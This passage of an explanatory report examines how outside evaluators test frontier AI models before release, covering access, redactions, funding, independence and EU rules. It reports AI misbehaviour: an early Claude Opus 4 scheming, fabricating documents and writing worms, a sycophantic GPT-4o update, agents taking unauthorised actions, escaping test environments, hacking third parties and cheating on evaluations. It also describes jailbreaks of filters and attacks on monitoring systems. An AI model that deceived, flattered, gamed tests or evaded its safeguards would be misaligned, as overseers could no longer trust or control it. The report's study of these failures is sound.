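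Such a ban would protect secrets, but if it applied to whole organisations, it would also make it harder for testers to compare models from different companies. METR's knowledge of models at four companies helped it judge whether Anthropic's Mythos 5 was roughly on trend.

Another person told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company considers crucial intellectual property. For example, the amount of computing power used to train a model would interest both a competitor and anyone trying to predict how capable the next model will be.

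According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators publish until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its work. It said evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish, but new evaluators need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a say over entire reports. It told Reuters that it usually cuts confidential details, and that evaluators are free to tell readers if the cuts were extensive.

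Neither reply really contradicts Reuters. Anthropic keeps the right to sign off newcomers' reports, which is a veto over the testers least able to resist it. It has reason to check their work, since an inexperienced team could misread a test or reveal something dangerous, but it could correct misreadings with a right to comment and remove dangerous details with a right to redact. OpenAI's reply is milder than its sample contracts, so the company may have changed its terms or may use its veto sparingly.

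Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said it couldn't publish all the relevant information because some could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

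Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a place to work and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that their access is almost the same as that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analysis, but it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

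OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for a first phase of embedded assessments. Its four partners include METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of that pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly fulfil that one.

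### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best test so far of Anthropic's terms is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. In about 100 pages, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR used data about models that Anthropic had not released, though it was not testing a single model before launch.

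METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed them forecasts of a future model's performance. They did most of this work before Anthropic announced employee-like access for the team of six.

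METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the speedup, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers when it did so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe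 without revealing what had been removed.

The main evidence left for readers is a set of benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. From these figures alone, a reader could reasonably believe that progress has barely sped up or that its pace has nearly tripled. METR's own estimate also relies on evidence that readers can't see.

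Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the missing material includes Anthropic's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. He thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for rapid acceleration is stronger than the public one. METR itself is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. This uncertainty is a reason to want more people to see the evidence, since an honest summary might have been enough only if it had pointed clearly in one direction.

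Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She says that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could simply verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She concludes that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. An accountant can approve a company's books without publishing every invoice, because other accountants know which rules to apply. METR has no such rules, so its readers need to see more of the evidence.

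Anthropic could remove facts from METR's report but could not suppress METR's verdict or stop it from criticising the company. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR, which had read both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

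### A committee asks for the missing pages

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic asking for the full report without redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

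Anthropic's reason is partly commercial and partly about safety. If AI is advancing dangerously fast, as Amodei argues, then publishing methods that help competitors go faster could do harm. But this argument applies to publication, not to withholding the report from a parliamentary committee, which doesn't build AI models. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic might worry about leaks or similar requests from other parliaments, but either worry would be a reason to let a few members read the report in a secure room rather than to refuse them altogether.

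Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report would not have been released otherwise. He suggests that the US Congress ask for the full version, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

A less drastic remedy would be to let an outsider judge the redactions. METR did this in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. It read the small amount of text that Anthropic planned to remove and commented on whether the cuts were appropriate. But in November 2026 Anthropic was cutting METR's own report, so METR could describe the cuts but could hardly judge them neutrally.

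### Money from the companies

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, will red-team Anthropic's newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, so the $1 billion is not simply a fee from Anthropic. But Anthropic is funding the evaluation work directly because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

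With a pooled fund, several developers would pay in and someone else would assign the evaluators, so an evaluator would not lose its client for publishing a harsh report. Currently, Anthropic can end the work or decline to renew it if it dislikes the results. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the problem, and waiting for a public fund might have meant years without any evaluation. But it could have asked other developers to help set up a fund before promising the money to one firm.

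In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, so it may meet that standard. But Accenture is also a big customer of Anthropic's, and it could want to please Anthropic without depending on it. If Accenture counts as one of the new firms whose reports Anthropic signs off, Anthropic chooses the evaluator, pays it and approves what it publishes.

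OpenAI pays assessors because it wants the field to have stable funding, and its rule that payment never depends on the results removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient. Assessors may still hope for another contract, which matters more to a small firm with one large client than to a firm with several. They can decline the money, but a group without donors may not be able to afford to.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, but it accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

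By a rough calculation, such a gift might be worth between about $100,000 and $500,000 at the current prices of Claude Mythos 5.2, depending on how many tokens the model read and how many it wrote. This assumes that METR made 385 attempts at its tasks and that each used 32 million tokens, the limit it set when testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for a total of about 12 billion. METR could pay that itself, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. But no donor can buy it access to an unreleased model, so a developer's main power over METR is the ability to withdraw that access.

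### How independent is METR?

Shortly after Amodei's essay, the writer SE Gyges published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), which argues that it is not. Gyges argues that METR is far too close to Anthropic to be independent, has too few staff, and has no authority over the company that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges thinks Amodei's proposal looks so inadequate that it resembles an attempt to evade oversight.

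METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. By that standard, Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic.

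METR's publications are the best answer to the charge of bias. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research and development, with catastrophic results, was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) then published an updated review, alongside the original, covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. In March, one of its staff had also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish these findings, or to state at the top of the November report how much Anthropic had removed.

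The objection about authority still applies despite METR's record. A bank supervisor can legally demand documents and order changes, while METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it and can't delay a release. METR therefore can't do all that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors implies. It describes its purpose more modestly, as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. It doesn't need legal powers for that, but it must be able to publish its evidence.

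Gyges also has a point about how few people did the work. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks adds up to about half a year of one person's time, which is little for studying one of the largest AI companies in the world. The team of six is an improvement, and METR's new funding should pay for more staff. The social ties will be harder to reduce, because few people know enough to do this work and many of them know each other. A second evaluator from outside that circle would help, but Accenture, which is outside it, has commercial ties to Anthropic.

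### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information ("OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks", Associated Press, October 2026).

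The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

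The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR, and OpenAI could also have had rules about what to share and how. Any company that gives evaluators access needs such rules. Outsiders can't say whether the dismissals were fair because they don't know what the researchers told METR, whether the rules were clear, or whether OpenAI enforced them equally against people who weren't critical of it.

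OpenAI does not seem to have punished METR. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour and found several new vulnerabilities. Less than a month later, OpenAI signed METR as an embedded assessor.

The effect on OpenAI's remaining staff may matter more. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told it that a bug might have affected the checkpoint, which allowed METR to rerun its tests. An employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs may wait for permission before passing on such a warning, or may never pass it on, and METR would have no way of knowing.

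## Has early access found safety problems in time to change a release?

An outside test makes a release safer only if the tester finds a problem, reports it before launch and convinces the developer that it is serious, and the developer then acts on it. The developer could change the model's training, its filters, the launch date or who gets access.

Few public cases clearly meet all four conditions. The largest count comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk. For 154 of these findings (86%), they could not find a specific and proportionate response that the company had documented and credited to the finding.

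That standard is strict because a developer that fixed a flaw without naming the finder counts as not having responded. The count also isn't limited to tests done before launch, so it can't show how often pre-release testing works. The individual cases are more useful for that.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version in situations where deceiving people would help the model reach a goal. The model fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write worms (programs that spread from one computer to another), according to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). Apollo had never seen an advanced model scheme and deceive so much. It advised Anthropic not to release this version, even inside the company.

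Apollo also thought the attempts probably wouldn't have worked in practice, and that this version wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Its advice was about how often the model schemed rather than how much damage it could do.

Anthropic kept training the model and released a later version. It said Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen. According to *Claude Opus 4*, a blogger's summary of the system card, Anthropic blamed problems in early training and said it had dealt with them in the final version.

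Apollo found a serious problem before launch, Anthropic accepted the finding, and the released model was different. Anthropic also published Apollo's advice, though it didn't have to. But Anthropic's staff had already seen the behaviour and would probably have worked on it anyway, so outsiders can't tell how much Apollo contributed. The widely reported scenario in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer came from Anthropic's own tests.

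Apollo doesn't appear to have tested the final version, so the evidence that the fix worked comes from Anthropic. This matters because more training can remove a bad behaviour or merely teach the model to avoid it in tests. An appendix to Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report describes how early alignment evaluations had influenced training. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks. Apollo could have helped to settle this for Opus 4 by trying new scenarios on the final version. It gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 when it tested that model the following January, because the model's responses so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

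### What government testers found in 2025

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on a person's behalf. ChatGPT Agent launched on 17 July and GPT-5 on 7 August, so the testers started at least six weeks before the first launch. OpenAI describes the work as an ongoing collaboration not tied to any one launch. This arrangement is a sensible way to deal with short access windows, since the testers don't have to start again with each new model.

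CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to control whatever the agent could reach during a user's session. OpenAI said CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked but attacked the released version. OpenAI also said it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them. The finding therefore came too late to change the release, though early access probably helped CAISI find the flaws sooner.

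Both institutes attacked several versions of Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", the filters meant to stop Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from helping with dangerous requests. The government researchers had access to the companies' models, filters and training data, according to CyberScoop. They got past Anthropic's filters using hidden instructions, coded messages and universal jailbreaks, which work for many forbidden requests, and they automated the search for better attacks. Burges Salmon reports that Anthropic responded by changing the filters' architecture and making targeted improvements.

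The companies published their accounts of this work in September 2025, after launching both Claude models, and left most of the findings undated. Some of the attacks may have come before a launch and others months after it. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's aim as helping developers strengthen their systems as well as informing governments, and a late finding can still serve that aim. A developer can also replace a filter after launch without withdrawing the model, so a late finding does less harm when the flaw is in a filter than when it is in the model itself, although criminals can still use the flaw until the developer fixes it.

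### Changed safeguards and changed documents in 2026

The clearest success of 2026 involved GPT-5.5. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak before the April launch, and OpenAI then changed the model's safeguards. But here too, UK AISI could not confirm that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

METR's tests of Anthropic's Mythos models were less likely to uncover a problem. METR (2026) published its summary on Mythos 5 on 9 June, the day Anthropic released the model's public version. Mythos 5 had solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it still occasionally misread subtle instructions. No rule required Anthropic to wait for tests hard enough to show the limit of the model's abilities, and it launched the model without them.

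METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 and could see the model's reasoning. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic reviewed and edited METR's summary, and METR approved the edited version before publishing it on 1 September (METR, 2026). A review like this can catch a developer drawing the wrong conclusion from its own data, but it is much less likely to reveal a fault that the developer hasn't measured.

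METR's other reviews that year changed documents, not releases. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. It gave METR a report, dated 11 February, on the risk of sabotage by the model, and sent a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions on 12 March, five weeks after the launch.

METR's criticism of Anthropic's February argument about automated AI research also came after the launch of Opus 4.6. METR pointed out that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the models. When METR published its review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. Readers got a more accurate account of the risk, and Anthropic may now treat later models more carefully, but customers had already been using Opus 4.6 for three months.

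### The GPT-4o update that felt "slightly off"

In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with an update to GPT-4o before launch, but the company released it anyway. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked like an improvement. For instance, OpenAI had begun to reward the model during training for the kinds of answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People often like being agreed with, so this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

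OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and a small number of ordinary users who tried it in a comparison test liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. With only the testers' impressions as grounds for delay, OpenAI relied on the positive test results and released the update.

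The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said the decision to launch was "the wrong call".

The comparison test shows a risk of early access in general. Its users were outsiders trying a model before its full release, and OpenAI treated their approval as a reason to launch it. People who enjoy being flattered are unlikely to report flattery as a fault, especially if the developer only asks them for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Specialist outside testers probably never saw the update, since OpenAI reserved external red teaming for its most advanced models and risky new products.

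Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* takes the testers' comments and the missing sycophancy test as signs that OpenAI released the update too early. That seems right, although the comments look like a clearer warning in hindsight than they could have at the time, and a company would release very little if it cancelled a launch whenever a tester found the tone odd.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over bad behaviour even when the numbers look good. It also planned to let interested users try some updates early and give feedback. If OpenAI keeps these promises when a launch is due, a vague warning should be harder to dismiss.

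### Problems that testers missed or never saw

Outside testers attacked Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026, but three days after launch the White House restricted the model because of a jailbreak. Testers can make only a limited number of attempts before a model launches, and anyone can try afterwards. Attack methods also improve. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so safeguards that passed earlier tests may not have withstood it.

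Other faults are outside what the tests cover. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on about 133 million conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. CAISI and UK AISI were testing how hard such filters were to beat for part of that time, but their tests could not reveal that Anthropic had left the filters off for some of its traffic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that most outside evaluations have not covered developers' live internal systems, where an evaluator might have noticed the gap. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026.

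According to Carrier Management (2026), UK AISI also revealed that month that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken potentially harmful actions aimed at real people and organisations during its own tests, and that one had created fake online identities to get into secure systems. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

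None of these actions caused real harm. UK AISI had given the models unrestricted internet access and turned off their hacking safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have used them under the same conditions. The results are a serious warning about what the models can do without safeguards, but they became public on 4 August, too late for either launch and eight weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners. The institute may well have told both companies earlier.

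That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had hacked third parties during testing (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). Cotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training after the incidents to improve safety. Accidents seem to have changed the companies' plans more than any outside evaluation on record.

### METR and Anthropic's early warning threshold

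METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best-known case of an outside evaluator questioning a developer's judgement about its own progress. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can reach this threshold by making as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. The threshold applies whether Anthropic observes the doubling or only expects it.

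In its review of 5 November, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though it was plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, while the public version gave it as less than 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July. METR's criticism was that Anthropic had sounded more confident in public than its evidence allowed, which is a narrower criticism than some headlines suggested.

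METR needed private data to make that criticism. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the same report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. The November review also drew on extensive internal data.

Anthropic was meanwhile revising what it told investors. On 26 October it warned in a stock market filing that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its review on 5 November, and on 10 November Anthropic announced in another filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current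 ones.

METR may have influenced the announcement. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review, so it presumably knew the conclusions before publication and perhaps before it changed the filing on 2 November. But Anthropic also had all the underlying data, and it was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it legal reasons to disclose a known risk whatever METR thought. The two judgements also differ, since METR was assessing models from July and Anthropic was making a forecast. The order of events is as consistent with a decision by Anthropic's lawyers and researchers as with influence from METR.

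Cotra (2026) went further than METR had. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she concluded from METR's public findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted review.

No release is known to have changed. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, after METR's review but before its own announcement. It wrote in the system card that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for recording critical AI development work, using AI to watch for threats from staff and AI systems, and testing alignment more systematically. In the 10 November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which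 future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

### Has an outside finding delayed a launch?

No developer appears to have said publicly that an outsider's finding made it postpone a major model. The nearest case may be gpt-oss, OpenAI's pair of downloadable models. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the launch so OpenAI could run more safety tests, and the models came out on 5 August. An outside review had led OpenAI to change its worst-case experiments on the models. That review could have contributed to the delay, but OpenAI hasn't said that it did.

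Other decisions have held back models for much longer. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its own findings. In June 2026, a White House directive cut off access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and a White House request limited GPT-5.6 to selected customers. Outside evaluators have no comparable power over releases. In the Belfer Center's study, policymakers took up 40 of 211 adverse findings, but only one of these cases involved binding action.

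No delay has been confirmed, but evaluators may still have caused one. Developers often keep their planned launch dates secret, so a developer could move a launch back by a week without anyone outside noticing. Changing a filter is also usually easier than changing the date, and it is the better response if it solves the problem. The situation is more worrying when only more training would help and the testers report two days before launch.

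### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure that the access AI companies have promised evaluators produces useful results. The title is right to distinguish access from evidence. METR had access to Mythos 5 but could not find the limit of its abilities, so a customer would have learned very little from being told that METR had tested the model.

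*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the testers measured and which claims the result supports. For example, when UK AISI turned off the safeguards on Mythos 5, it measured what the model could do without them. The 19 unauthorised actions are evidence of how the model tends to behave under those conditions, but not of how often customers would see such behaviour.

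Models can also make evaluation results unreliable by cheating. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. If a model finds the answer key instead of breaking into a system, a high score mostly shows that it is good at exploiting the test.

Pre-release access is still worth pushing for. METR could not have calculated the figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's public report, and UK AISI could not have warned OpenAI about GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch without seeing them. But useful evidence changes a release only if someone acts on it. Experts with all the access they needed gave OpenAI a hint that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI launched it anyway.

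### Why the record is biased

Developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) also note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most information about AI's risks has come from the companies themselves.

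Developers published most of the accounts of successful fixes, including those of the government tests in 2025. A developer has good reason to publicise a flaw it fixed before launch, and much less reason to mention one it knew about and left in place, so these accounts can make early access look better than it is.

Unpublicized fixes, by contrast, would make the measured response rate too low. The Belfer Center's researchers found a documented response to 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14%. If developers had fixed half of the other 154 without crediting anyone, the true share would be about 57%. Nobody knows how close half is to the real proportion. The study also leaves out problems that testers reported privately and never published, and developers may have fixed those most readily.

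Even complete disclosure would not show what would have happened without the test. Anthropic's staff had seen much of what Apollo saw in Claude Opus 4, so Apollo's advice may have made the company act faster, or made no difference. Developers could reduce this uncertainty by listing the problems they know about before they read an outside tester's report, then publishing that list and the tester's findings after launch, with the date of each fix. Readers could then see which problems only the outside testers had found.

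Such lists would still omit problems that developers fixed because they expected to be tested. A developer that expects UK AISI to attack its filters in May may repair them in April, and the testers then won't find those flaws.

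## What do laws, pledges and standards require?

The EU comes closest to requiring outside tests before a release. California and New York only require developers to disclose some facts about outside testing. The pledges that companies signed in autumn 2026 leave nearly all the details to the companies.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most advanced general-purpose models and reduce the risks they find, but it doesn't require outsiders to run the tests. The requirement for outside testing comes from the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories that follow the Code have a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to find their own. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed that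 only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the safety rules. There was talk of removing the outside-testing requirement during the drafting, but the final version kept it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, qualified independent evaluators must test it for systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. These risks always include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and mass manipulation.

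A signatory can skip the outside test for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that counts as a safe reference. To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different way of causing harm or score higher on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't raise the risk. There must also be no other reason to think it more dangerous. For example, a model that matches its predecessor in biology but is much better at hacking would need an outside test for hacking only.

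The company makes this comparison itself but must justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. A model that skipped outside testing can apparently serve as the reference for the next one. If so, a series of small gains could add up to a large one without any outside testing.

A signatory may also release a model without outside evaluation if it can't find qualified evaluators. It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

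### What the Code means by enough access and enough time

Under the Code, evaluators get "adequate" access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, the access includes the model's activations, gradients and raw reasoning, and a helpful-only version. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether by accepted best practice, the state of the art or something newer. A developer can't tell from that definition whether a test of hacking ability requires gradients. Charnock and colleagues devised their access levels, AL1 to AL3, partly to fill this gap.

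The Code is more specific about time. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. This period covers adapting, debugging and running the tests and analysing the results, but not making repairs.

Suppose a developer wants to launch on Monday 30 November 2026 and keep the last five business days before launch for repairs. The testers would need the model by Monday 26 October. If the developer had to find an evaluator through a public call, it would need to open the call by 28 September, nine weeks before launch, and choose someone as soon as the call closed.

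Anthropic, a signatory, gave UK AISI three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and METR ten with Mythos 5.1. Both periods are well short of the 20 days that the Code treats as normal. This does not prove a breach, since the 20 days are only a guideline and another evaluator may have had longer.

An "independent external" evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. The company can still pay the evaluator, but a small firm earning most of its income from one developer would probably not qualify. The definition protects the evaluator's conclusions more clearly than its right to publish them.

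### Who sees the results

By the time a model goes on sale, the signatory must give the AI Office a report on it, with only the redactions that national security law requires. A signatory acting in good faith can submit a shorter interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later, so officials may get the full evidence after the public gets the model.

The report must describe what access and resources outside evaluators had, why the company chose those evaluators, and whether and how their findings influenced the decision to release. Outsiders lack this information in most of the cases from 2025 and 2026. However, the public is entitled only to a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The company can remove commercially sensitive details.

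The Code gives evaluators clearer rights after a model's release. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe, a signatory must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for judging applications. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These protections come close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. For pre-release evaluations, the Code has no comparable requirement to publish selection criteria or limit on delaying reports.

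### Signatures and enforcement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that signed the Code in summer 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the AI Act.

The companies' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The reason was that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, not that outside testers had too little time. Some lawyers argue that the Act's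 exemption for research covers such incidents. If they are right, the exemption could also limit what the Commission can do about a model before its release.

Enforcement also depends on having enough skilled people. When the Code came out, its drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and to recruit the way UK AISI does, with headhunters and pay that is unusually high for government. They warned that the best candidates would otherwise go to institutes like UK AISI.

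### California and New York

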